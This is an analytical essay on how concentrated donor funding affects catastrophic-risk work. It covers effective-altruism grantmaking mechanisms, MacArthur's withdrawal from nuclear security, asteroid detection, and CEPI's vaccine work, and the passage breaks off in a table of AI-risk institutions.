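The model also assumes that the organisation's existing donors don't react. A comment on Murphy's *Proposal* (2022), a forum post that urged EA to spread its funding, described what Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears call the hidden zero problem. It arises when, for example, a charity wants $10 million and a foundation always covers the shortfall. If small donors give $9 million instead of $8 million, the foundation gives $1 million instead of $2 million, and the charity's budget doesn't change. The extra million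 still does some good, because the foundation can spend what it saved on something else. In the invented example, replacing an inside dollar with an outside one is worth 0.35 − 0.07 = 0.28. But the charity has spent money bidding for outside funds and has no more to spend on its work, so its director has little reason to bid unless the foundation agrees not to cut its grant.

### How patrons changed the civil rights movement

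Mission drift is the hardest part of the model to estimate. An organisation rarely announces that it changed its plans to get money, and its staff may believe they would have changed them anyway. Historians and sociologists have looked for drift in the American civil rights movement, where much of the evidence survives.

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared the timing of foundation grants and black protest from the 1950s to 1980. They found that the money mostly followed the protests, so patrons hadn't created the movement. But the grants favoured moderate organisations with professional staff over groups that organised ordinary people. They called this channelling, in which patrons strengthened one part of the movement without having to bribe or silence the rest.

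Comparing dates can show who acted first, but not what would have happened if the same money had gone to more radical groups. Professional organisations might have grown anyway once there were new civil rights laws to enforce, and protest could have faded for many reasons besides money.

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was known for fighting lynching and mob violence when it sought support from the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis draws on archives to argue that the fund used its money to shift the NAACP's focus from fighting racial violence to education. She calls this "movement capture".

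Letters between a charity and its funder are better evidence of influence than dates are, but this is a single case, and the NAACP's leaders had reasons of their own to care about schools. The campaign on education also led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Someone could accept everything Francis says about the fund's influence and still think the new programme was good. In the model, *d* would then be negative. But people who feared lynching in the 1930s might have disagreed, because they had lost some of their strongest defender's attention.

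These studies apply only loosely to AI risk. Civil rights patrons funded a movement that already existed, while Campos and Schiff describe AI risk as an elite-led cause that has been close to its major donors since its early years. Those donors had much less grassroots activity to redirect, and nobody knows what the field would have worked on without them.

Campos and Schiff also describe a charity influencing its donor, with an awkward result. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which by then worried that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the first investor in the company, whose stated mission was to build AGI. An organisation that courts rich people can't control what they do with the rest of their money.

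### The Long-Term Future Fund

Until 2026, many people with a small or unusual proposal went to the Long-Term Future Fund for money. From 2017, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 per grant.

The manager who listed the alternatives in 2024 argued that something like the fund had to exist. It paid for researchers outside the AI companies, who could criticise those companies more freely than people who hoped to work there. It helped people change careers, and usually more than two-thirds of each group of MATS scholars applied. It could also support work that other donors had dropped to avoid embarrassment. The manager thought that doing all this required a budget of close to $1 million at minimum, enough to pay for about ten years of one person's work. People had discussed leaving these jobs to others in early 2022, but nearly three years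 later many of the proposed replacements hadn't appeared.

By the middle of 2026 the managers had changed their minds. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them wrote that other grantmakers now ran large AI safety programmes and that the managers had better uses for their time. The same manager also complained that some of the most exciting grants, which went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time the manager had begun to consider only grants the Centre could comfortably handle.

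So the example is too generous in putting mission drift inside EA at zero. The manager thought the Centre's caution was reasonable, and most of the fund's grants caused no trouble. But an applicant whose idea was slightly too awkward would have been affected without knowing why.

The managers planned to send about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation, said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it couldn't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to recommend the new one. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too. So someone with $500 to give to this cause has fewer funds with a track record to choose from.

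### Whether larger organisations can diversify

After FTX collapsed, nearly everyone in EA agreed that its organisations should have more donors. One forum member, who had calculated that a single funder supplied 89% of the money, doubted that the larger organisations could find them. An organisation with a budget under about $500,000 might find several donors, but one that spent up to $5 million would struggle, and above that it was "basically impossible". Ordinary members couldn't fill the gap. If about 1,000 of them took well-paid jobs in order to donate, they might give $25 million to $50 million a year, when the movement was directing nearly $1 billion.

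Murphy had suggested that no funder should supply more than about 10% of the money for an important cause. A commenter showed how hard that would be using the example of a donor who gives $150 million of a cause's $200 million. Other people would have to add $200 million to halve the donor's share from 75% to 37.5%, and by the same arithmetic they would have to add $1.3 billion to reach 10%. The donor could get there much faster by giving less, but the people working on the cause would not want to lose the money.

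Other members thought this too gloomy because it treated EA's donors as the only ones available. GiveWell, for example, raises much of its money outside the movement. One reader suspected that many organisations never try outside funders because building the relationships can take years. When Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, Lightcone raised more than $1.1 million in a month. But few organisations have a website that so many readers would miss, and GiveWell's donors can see how many children bed nets save, so neither example is much help to an institute that writes confidential reports on AI security.

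Organisations can also spend less. A charity that gets half its income from its main funder could stop depending on it by halving its budget, but would probably do much less. Cutting salaries may backfire, because insecure jobs usually have to pay more. One member wrote that they ask for higher pay when funding is uncertain, since they might soon have to change careers.

A group could also sell services, which would show whether anyone wants them. A forecasting group, for example, could find customers among banks. But future generations can't buy anything, and a group that depended on its banking clients would gradually spend more time on interest rates than on pandemics.

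A second donor also makes an organisation more secure, which the model leaves out. Replying to Murphy, a forum member called Larks asked how much money from a new donor an organisation with one dominant donor would accept in place of another $100 from the existing one. If its director would take $80, the added security makes each dollar from the new donor worth 25 cents more. Larks also pointed out that the new donor needn't give anything yet, because it could step in after the main one failed. That works only if the new donor already knows the organisation and can decide before the staff leave.

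The pessimists were right about most large AI safety groups in 2024. Their case is weaker now that many people at AI companies have money to give, though a group that investigates those companies may not benefit much. A large biosecurity laboratory has better prospects, because health ministries and ordinary foundations already worry about pandemics.

### Combining several donors' judgements

New donors don't always bring new opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process (short for "simulation process") to try to preserve disagreement.

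Each evaluator, or "recommender", estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, which usually falls as the applicant receives more. An evaluator might score the first $100,000 for a laboratory at 10, the second $100,000 at 4, and the first $100,000 for a think tank at 6. With $200,000 to give, the evaluator would give $100,000 to each. With $300,000, the laboratory would get a second $100,000. The donor makes similar estimates for the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator directs. Software then calculates the grants, and everyone can discuss the results and change their numbers.

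The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process is designed to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). It can therefore fund a project that one of six evaluators scores 10 and the others score 0. A committee that averaged its members' scores would favour projects that nobody objects to. It would give the first project only 1.7 and rank it below one that everyone scored 3.

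This means the choice of evaluators matters a lot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants, all from Jaan Tallinn's money. The three evaluators on the fund's "Freedom Track" recommended $13.99 million, or 41% of the total, though the fund had expected them to recommend $2 million to $4 million. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had received $54,000 a year earlier. In 2025 it got recommendations for $1.6 million, almost all from those three evaluators.

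Most of the $1.6 million was a matching pledge, which the institute could claim only by raising money elsewhere. The fund introduced these pledges in 2025, partly to bring in other donors, and they made up $9.7 million of the round. If the fund pays $3 for every dollar raised, an organisation needs about $333,000 from others to unlock $1 million, but at 50 cents per dollar it needs $2 million. The pledges diversify funding only if the other money is new. One commenter on Habryka's announcement thought that a lot of matching doesn't bring in extra money, and that it would be odd to let Moskovitz's grants through Coefficient unlock more of his money elsewhere.

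The fund's evaluators also have little time for each application. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) describes helping to evaluate over 200 applications for the 2026 round. Evaluators are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. He spent more, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method but lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. It also has several donors, who divide the cost of any project they all want in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor is giving away $10 million and another $5 million. The first wants to give a laboratory up to $100,000, and the second up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone:

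First donor: $66,667

Second donor: $33,333 + $50,000 = $83,333

This rule gives donors less reason to wait and hope that somebody else pays. Donors see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can leave at any time until they lock in their grants. Those who don't pay within two months of locking in can't take part again. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that goes through them and the platform charges 3%, so a $1 million grant costs a donor up to $1.05 million.

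Habryka's tentative list of first-round donors totaled about $24.3 million, including $10 million from Tallinn and $5 million from Moskovitz. The effective number of funders was therefore about 4, compared with 1.4 for catastrophic risks as a whole in 2025. But Tallinn's $10 million depended on the others providing at least $10 million. Without Moskovitz, the others had promised only about $9.3 million, so if he had withdrawn, the round could have lost Tallinn's money as well.

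The evaluators are less varied than the donors. The seven on the first list included Yudkowsky, the president of his institute, Habryka himself and a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. A health official or a trade unionist would probably disagree with them more than they disagree with each other. The best remedy is for donors to use their option of bringing their own evaluators. The field is also so small that friends and former colleagues can end up judging each other. Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid one apparent conflict of interest, and a reader replied that bias in who gets the grants was a bigger worry.

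No donor on the platform can veto another's grant. This protects unpopular ideas but can also let through dangerous ones, as a commenter on Murphy's post had warned about uncoordinated funders in general. A project can go ahead with one funder's support even if the other 99 think it would make a catastrophe more likely. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and their mistakes are independent, then with ten funders the project has a 40% chance of getting money. Lightcone's donors can read each other's objections before deciding, so they should make fewer mistakes than ten strangers would. The worst result for most projects is wasted money, but donors would be wise to agree on a veto among themselves for research that could help someone build a weapon.

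### Where small donors matter most

The platform is open to anyone likely to give at least $50,000 in a round, which rules out most people. But an organisation can operate on smaller gifts if it stays small. Balsa Research campaigns against the Jones Act, an American shipping law, rather than working on extinction risk, but it has published unusually clear accounts. In the fundraising letter that Zvi reproduced, Balsa reports that it brings in around $100,000 in a typical year, roughly enough to keep operating. In 2025 it received $280,000, which let it hire a full-time analyst in Washington. It now wants $650,000 to grow as fast as it sensibly can, which would take 1,300 donors giving $500 each.

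A thousand small donors are unlikely to jointly demand a new programme, and few ask for reports. An organisation that relies on them can still drift from its mission if it learns that frightening emails raise more money than careful ones. Small donations to a well-funded laboratory may also only replace money that a foundation would otherwise have given.

Small donors matter much more in politics. Some partisan groups, and especially candidates, can't take certain kinds of institutional money. American law bars charities from supporting candidates and companies from giving directly to federal candidates, and it limits how much each person can give. A billionaire who likes a candidate's views on AI can pay for independent advertising but can't cover the campaign's payroll. A supporter's $100 donation to that campaign is therefore much less likely to replace money that a foundation would have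 given.

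## Nuclear, asteroid and pandemic work organised by others

Scientists, politicians and doctors were trying to prevent catastrophes, and raising money for the work, decades before effective altruism began. Their record is the best guide to what the field could achieve without the movement. Astronomers and the American government have found nearly all the largest asteroids that come near the Earth. Nuclear groups have fared worse, and lost about a third of their private funding when one foundation withdrew.

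### How to tell an outside effort

An effort counts as outside EA if its founders, main funders and stated reasons came from elsewhere. Staffing also matters. A few effective altruists on staff make little difference, but an office that hired everyone through EA groups could follow the movement's priorities without taking its money.

The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in Congress, does not count as independent of effective altruism, because Open Philanthropy effectively created it and paid for its fellows. The Gates Foundation does count. It values measured results as much as effective altruists do, but it has been giving money away since 2000, about a decade before the movement began.

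| Effort | Founders and staff | Main funders | Stated reason | Later links to EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1945 | Scientists from the atomic bomb project, later editors and policy experts | Foundations and individual donors | To warn the public about the bomb | Jaan Tallinn joined its board of sponsors |
| Pugwash conferences, 1957 | Scientists from both sides of the Cold War | An industrialist, later foundations | Scientists' duty to help prevent nuclear war | None prominent |
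| Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2001 | A media owner and a former senator, with many former officials | Its founder, later other donors and foundations | To keep nuclear material from terrorists and prevent nuclear war | Open Philanthropy grants for biosecurity |
| International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, 2007 | Doctors and peace campaigners | Governments, above all Norway's, and foundations | The suffering nuclear weapons cause | Support for its treaty from the Future of Life Institute |
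| Spaceguard and DART, 1990s to 2022 | Astronomers and engineers | The American government | To protect the public | None prominent |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, 2017 | Governments and foundations, with vaccine scientists | The same governments and foundations | To have vaccines ready for epidemics | None prominent |

All six began outside EA, though five of them had to, because they started before the movement existed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now has mixed funding, so while it's still good evidence that people outside EA can start such work, it's weaker evidence that they can sustain all of it.

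### What the nuclear organisations achieved

Scientists in Chicago who had helped build the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. The clock gives journalists a reason to write about nuclear war every year, but nobody can trace a particular treaty or dismantled warhead to it.

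In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other intellectuals called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting, which 22 people attended in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. The Pugwash movement's private meetings let Soviet and American scientists try out ideas that their governments weren't ready to propose, including ways to detect nuclear tests. The movement can fairly claim to have helped with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but so can the official negotiators and the many parents who feared radioactive fallout. It shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

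Pugwash still depends on donors outside EA. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that Andrew Carnegie endowed in 1911, lists $500,000 for U.S. Pugwash in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has achievements that are easier to identify. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, started it with the former senator Sam Nunn and pledged $250 million. In 2002 American and Russian officials wanted to remove about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least one bomb, from a research institute near Belgrade. The Yugoslav government also wanted help with the institute's spent fuel, which American officials had no authority to fund. NTI offered $5 million for that, which the American government couldn't have done in time, and the uranium went to Russia.

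NTI later moved into biosecurity, where Open Philanthropy became an important donor and helped pay for the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which compares how well countries are prepared for epidemics.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) grew out of an older association of doctors. Its members argued that governments should ban nuclear weapons because of what they do to people, as earlier campaigners had argued about landmines. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences, and 122 countries voted in July 2017 for a treaty banning the weapons. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty came into force in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it, so nobody has dismantled a warhead because of it. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful, as the landmine treaty did with landmines even in some countries that never signed it. That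 could take decades, and landmines were never as central to any country's defence.

Philanthropy's strongest claim to have helped comes from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 Carnegie paid for a Harvard study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. Nunn and his fellow senator Richard Lugar used the study to persuade Congress to spend $400 million on securing and destroying the weapons. The programme later deactivated more than 7,600 warheads. The senators might have acted without the study, but it was cheap and available when they needed it.

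In 2001 Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president of the MacArthur Foundation, said that many analysts doubted whether private support had a major impact on the end of the Cold War (Persbo and Seyle, *Reclaiming Relevance*, 2025). The number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 to roughly 13,500. Presidents and general secretaries made most of those cuts, and nobody knows how many they would have made without outside advice.

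### Why the MacArthur Foundation left

The MacArthur Foundation began funding nuclear work in the 1980s. Its *Nuclear Challenges* puts that support at $460 million over three decades, and another $100 million from 2015 to 2020. In early 2021 the foundation told grantees that it was leaving the field.

Estimates of its share of private nuclear funding vary a good deal:

| Source of the estimate | All private nuclear funding | MacArthur's share | MacArthur's money |
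|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9m | 54% | $28m |
| ORS Impact, MacArthur's evaluators | $81m | 45% | $36m |
| Alexandra Toma, yearly average | $47m | 32% | $15m |

The first two estimates appear in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, which a Longview employee posted on the EA Forum. The third comes from *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022). MacArthur's own figure of $100 million over six years, or about $17 million a year, is the best check on these estimates, and it fits Toma's much better than the other two. A foundation may record all of a three-year grant in the year it makes the award, so one busy year can make its share look unusually large. MacArthur probably supplied about a third of the money in a typical year and half or more in some years.

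The MacArthur Foundation's official reason for closing its nuclear programme was that the programme would miss its targets. Julia Stasch, who became president in 2014, had replaced many of the foundation's programmes with a few "Big Bets", large efforts that each had a time limit. According to the foundation, the nuclear bet was supposed to produce a more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and, by 2030, wide commitment among countries to a negotiated agreement on material that can be used in bombs. ORS Impact reported in 2020 that grantees had made a real difference, but it saw no clear route to either goal in time. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by three of the programme's managers, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, gives this as the reason for the closure.

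That explains why MacArthur gave up on the bet, but not why it left the whole field. As Persbo and Seyle point out, it could have chosen a more modest goal. The evaluation tested only whether one strategy would meet its deadlines and didn't assess whether nuclear grants in general were worth making. MacArthur describes the programme on its website as time-limited, but the programme ended before either of its deadlines and, according to a note in the final evaluation, earlier than planned.

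Staff changes probably mattered too. John Palfrey became president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had run the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to lead the Ploughshares Fund, another nuclear grantmaker. Joan Rohlfing, the president of NTI, thought that Palfrey and the board had decided climate change and social justice were more important, according to *Why aren’t EA funders funding the NTI* (2022), a discussion on EA's forum. Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy that foundations have to end some programmes to change with the times.

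Grantees thought the timetable had been unrealistic from the start. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association pointed out in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that experts and officials had been trying to limit nuclear bomb material since the 1960s. A foundation that expected a breakthrough in five or ten years was likely to be disappointed, however good its grantees were.

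The MacArthur Foundation still called reducing nuclear risk "an existential issue" in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, as it prepared to leave the field. A funder outside EA can take extinction seriously and still move on when results come too slowly.

### What happened to its grantees

MacArthur spent about $30 million over three years as it ended its nuclear grantmaking, which gave its grantees far more warning than FTX's grantees had. The largest part, $12.8 million, went to ten established organisations as flexible support. Other grants paid for research that questioned nuclear deterrence and for bringing new kinds of people into the field.

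The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stood to lose its largest grant, $335,000 a year out of a budget of about $1.2 million. Its director wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" to ask for help (Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*). He later told Inside Philanthropy that the Center was very stable and would adjust. So a group can survive losing more than a quarter of its income if it has some warning and other donors to ask. But Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the withdrawal was already disruptive.

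The fullest account is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which draws on interviews with 68 people. Nearly half of the ten established organisations had found at least some replacement money. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, partly because of the lack of money. If that was common, MacArthur's exit undid some of what its final grants were paying for.

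The evaluators rated progress with the established organisations as "good", the highest score they gave. That looks generous, since more than half of those organisations had found no replacement funding. MacArthur commissioned the evaluation, and many of the people interviewed were its grantees, who had reasons to be polite. But the evaluators said frankly that the same people had led the field for decades, that its organisations had little shared identity, and that it had not built public support for its policies. A movement like EA could have helped to create a shared identity and perhaps to build public support, though EA's own record on bringing in new leaders is not much better.

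MacArthur's departure was also part of a long decline that began before the Cold War ended, as donors left and few replaced them. Persbo and Seyle cite figures from Wallerstein showing that the number of foundations funding international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme from 2008 to 2014 but had always meant it to be temporary, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

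### Who replaced MacArthur

EA funders noticed the gap early. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, asked experts where help was needed, as it describes in *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*. One of its funds also paid for part of Toma's report. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants, and expected to give about $10 million a year.

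Toma therefore calculated that the field would be only about $5 million a year short once MacArthur's last grants ran out. But most of Longview's money was to come from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which closed when FTX collapsed. Longview had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear policy in 2023. Without the expected $10 million, the shortfall grows to $15 million a year, and the field's total falls from $47 million to about $32 million. Open Philanthropy had raised its standards for new grants and did not step in.

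A mixed group of funders has since made up part of the loss. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced a consortium with up to $10.2 million, of which Carnegie promised up to $4 million over two years. The other founding members were Founders Pledge, Longview, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members read the same applications but decide separately what to fund. Persbo and Seyle think the arrangement could attract new donors, though both work for PAX sapiens.

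The first round drew nearly 500 applications, and the members awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Carnegie's separate list of grants shows that the foundation, which has no roots in EA, paid about $2.99 million of this, or 55%. Longview, an EA funder, contributed to ten of the 12 projects.

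Carnegie also announced about $5.2 million for other nuclear projects on the same day. With the consortium's grants, that makes roughly $10.7 million, less than MacArthur used to give in an average year. Much of it isn't new money, because Carnegie has funded nuclear work since 1983. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium found over $68 million worth of promising proposals in its first round. The consortium's grants covered about 8% of that.

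Nuclear groups suffered badly when they lost a funder that supplied about a third of their private money. The loss came while the danger was growing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Ploughshares, *The New START treaty expired*, 2026). Coefficient Giving directed about 83% of EA-linked spending on catastrophic risks in 2025, so its withdrawal would do far more damage.

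### Finding the asteroids

The search for dangerous asteroids went better, partly because astronomers could count them. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1990 the House of Representatives asked NASA to study the danger, and a committee of astronomers responded in 1992 with a plan for a network of telescopes. They called it the Spaceguard Survey, after an asteroid-warning system in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

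Money was slow to arrive. Then, in July 1994, pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. That same week a House committee told NASA to plan a catalogue of large objects. In 1998 NASA accepted a target of finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to ruin harvests around the world if they hit.

By 2011 astronomers had found about 911 of an estimated 981 large near-Earth asteroids, or 93%. They can estimate how many are missing by checking how many of the asteroids a new telescope detects are already in the catalogue. If it detects 200 large asteroids and 186 are already listed, the catalogue is probably about 93% complete. This works only if the new telescope doesn't tend to miss the same asteroids as the old ones. NASA's WISE telescope was a good choice because it detects heat, so it could see dark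 asteroids that reflect too little sunlight for ordinary telescopes.

None of the large asteroids found so far is likely to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Suppose that one hits every 500,000 years on average. Before the search, the chance of an impact in a given century was about 1 in 5,000. If 93% of the asteroids turn out to be harmless for that century, the remaining chance is:

1/5,000 × 7% = about 1 in 71,000

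The search for asteroids has given people much less reason to fear them, but it doesn't cover comets that arrive from the outer solar system with little warning.

NASA did worse with smaller objects. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers had found less than half by then. Congress had not provided nearly enough money. NASA spent only about $4 million on the programme in 2009, though annual spending rose roughly tenfold over the next five years.

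In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a non-profit founded by scientists and former astronauts, announced a $450 million space telescope to search for asteroids, but it raised only a few million dollars from private donors. NASA is now building its own infrared telescope to finish the search.

Finding an asteroid is useful only if somebody can do something about it. In September 2022 NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft weighing more than half a tonne into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash cut the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit, previously 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. That was about 27 times the 73-second change NASA had set as the minimum for success. Debris flying off the surface added to the push.

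DART showed that the method works on one small asteroid that was never going to hit the Earth. A rocky object a kilometre wide would have around 250 times the mass, so moving it would take more spacecraft, a heavier one or many more years of warning. The survey complements DART by providing that warning.

Spaceguard needed only some persistent astronomers and a few interested members of Congress, not a movement. The astronomers already had jobs, the search used skills they were proud of, and officials could see each year how close it was to its goal of finding 90% of large near-Earth asteroids. Supporting it didn't require anyone to change their diet, career or moral philosophy. No industry made money from asteroids, so none had a reason to object.

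### Vaccines for epidemics

Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Scientists had developed a promising vaccine about a decade earlier, but no company expected to earn enough from it to pay for large trials. The governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in response. It opened in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, Gates and Wellcome, and hoped to raise $1 billion for its first five years.

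CEPI pays for vaccines that drug companies neglect. Its first targets were Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. In 2018 it funded Oxford researchers to work on a MERS vaccine, and two years later they used the same technology in the Covid-19 vaccine that AstraZeneca sold. Nobody at CEPI knew that a different coronavirus would cause the next pandemic, but preparing for a related one proved useful.

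CEPI also moved quickly when the pandemic began. It announced its first three vaccine projects in January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. One was with Moderna, whose vaccine worked extremely well. Another, at the University of Queensland, ended that December because the vaccine could cause false positive HIV tests. CEPI eventually backed more than a dozen candidates, which was sensible when nobody knew which would succeed. But it deserves only part of the credit for the successful vaccines. The American government gave Moderna far more money, and Pfizer and BioNTech developed their vaccine without CEPI funding.

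Sharing the vaccines went much worse. CEPI helped run COVAX, a scheme meant to deliver two billion doses worldwide by the end of 2021. It passed one billion only in January 2022. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, restricted exports during its own severe outbreak. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières had warned that CEPI's contracts did too little to guarantee poor countries access. CEPI had little power over a company like Moderna in any case, because it had provided so little of the company's funding.

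In 2022 CEPI asked for $3.5 billion over five years, mainly so that the world could have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first Covid vaccine to win approval after full trials in a Western country took 326 days. At the first large fundraising conference, donors promised about $1.5 billion, less than half of what CEPI wanted, even though Covid had just killed millions. Persbo and Seyle mention a "panic-neglect" cycle in pandemic policy, in which governments spend freely during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards.

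CEPI's vaccines could help against an engineered virus if it resembled one that scientists had prepared for. They wouldn't prevent anyone from making it, and a virus designed to evade vaccines could spread widely within 100 days. EA's funders have taken a particular interest in what this approach leaves out:

- checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies don't sell someone the parts of a dangerous virus
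- testing sewage for new pathogens
- masks and air-cleaning equipment that would protect essential workers against any airborne germ
- mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from reversed molecules that immune systems might not recognise

Effective altruists weren't completely alone in working on extreme pandemics. Governments banned biological weapons in a treaty that took effect in 1975, though it has no inspectors, and the American government has published guidance on screening DNA orders. EA's money often went to institutions that other people had founded. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which dates from 1998 and whose first director, D. A. Henderson, had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox. These institutions already had experts, but few other donors were willing to pay them to think about outbreaks much worse than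 Covid.

### When other people step forward

This work seems easier to organise without a movement when people can see the hazard, governments want it reduced, a profession already knows what to do, and somebody can measure progress. The table adds two newer risks for comparison.

| Risk | Visible hazard | State interest | Existing profession | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Craters, and the comet that hit Jupiter | Modest, with no opposition | Astronomers | Share of objects found |
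| Nuclear war | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Strong, but some states want the weapons | Physicists, diplomats and soldiers | Number of warheads, but not the chance of war |
| Natural epidemics | Ebola and Covid | Strong during outbreaks, weaker later | Doctors and vaccine scientists | Days to a vaccine, doses delivered |
| Engineered pandemics | None confirmed so far | Mixed, and partly secret | Biologists, some of whom the rules would restrict | Share of DNA orders checked |
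| Advanced AI | Some incidents, no catastrophe | Strong, but governments also want the technology | Young, and largely employed by AI companies | No agreed measure |

Government interest helps only when the government wants to remove the danger. The harm nuclear weapons do is obvious, and thousands of experts understand them, but governments keep them because they believe the weapons make them safer. Toma compares the $42 million a year she expected private donors to give after MacArthur left with the $63.4 billion a year the American government spends on its nuclear forces, roughly 1,500 times as much. Governments have no similar reason to preserve the threat from asteroids. AI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, and AI companies also have a commercial motive that has no real equivalent in the nuclear case.

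Measurable targets can hurt a programme as well as help it. The 90% target made it easy for NASA to show that Spaceguard was working. MacArthur also set targets with dates, but its grantees couldn't make Russia or Pakistan negotiate, so the targets mostly gave the foundation a reason to leave the field. A similar target for AI might only reward whatever is easy to count, such as the number of companies that sign a pledge.

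Scientists sometimes act before a hazard is visible. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror life, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic and that researchers shouldn't make them. Nobody had made one, and doing so was probably at least a decade away. Open Philanthropy had supported some of the work behind the warning, so it's a poor example of what happens without EA. But it does show that a profession can act early when the evidence comes from its own members and few people have yet built careers or companies on the dangerous work.

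These cases also make outside efforts look more successful than they usually are, because people remember the ones that lasted. Nobody has counted the institutes that ran out of money or the proposals that no senator read. Some of the successes were slow. NASA adopted its asteroid target 18 years after Alvarez's theory, which was fine for a danger that arrives every few hundred thousand years but would be a serious problem for one that might arrive within ten years.

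Work on engineered pandemics and advanced AI therefore depends more on donors who will give before the danger is obvious or easy to measure. EA has supplied many of those donors, but the practice is older than EA. Carnegie paid Harvard to study the Soviet arsenal before anyone knew whether any warheads would go missing.

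## AI risk campaigns and institutions with other organisers

The risk from advanced AI is hard for people outside EA to organise against, because the worst harms haven't happened and many of the experts work for AI companies. Governments, mathematicians and the companies' own staff have started organising anyway. The table applies the four tests from the nuclear and asteroid cases to eight efforts.

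| Effort | Founders | Main funders | Staff or members | Stated reason | Independent of EA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The British government | Researchers, many from AI companies, some with EA links | National security and public safety | Yes, except for some staff |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | Mainly the British government | Academics, and advisers whom governments chose | To tell officials what the evidence shows | Mostly |
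| Future of Life Institute | Jaan Tallinn, two physicists and others | Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and others | Mixed | To steer powerful technology away from disaster | Mixed on founders and funders |
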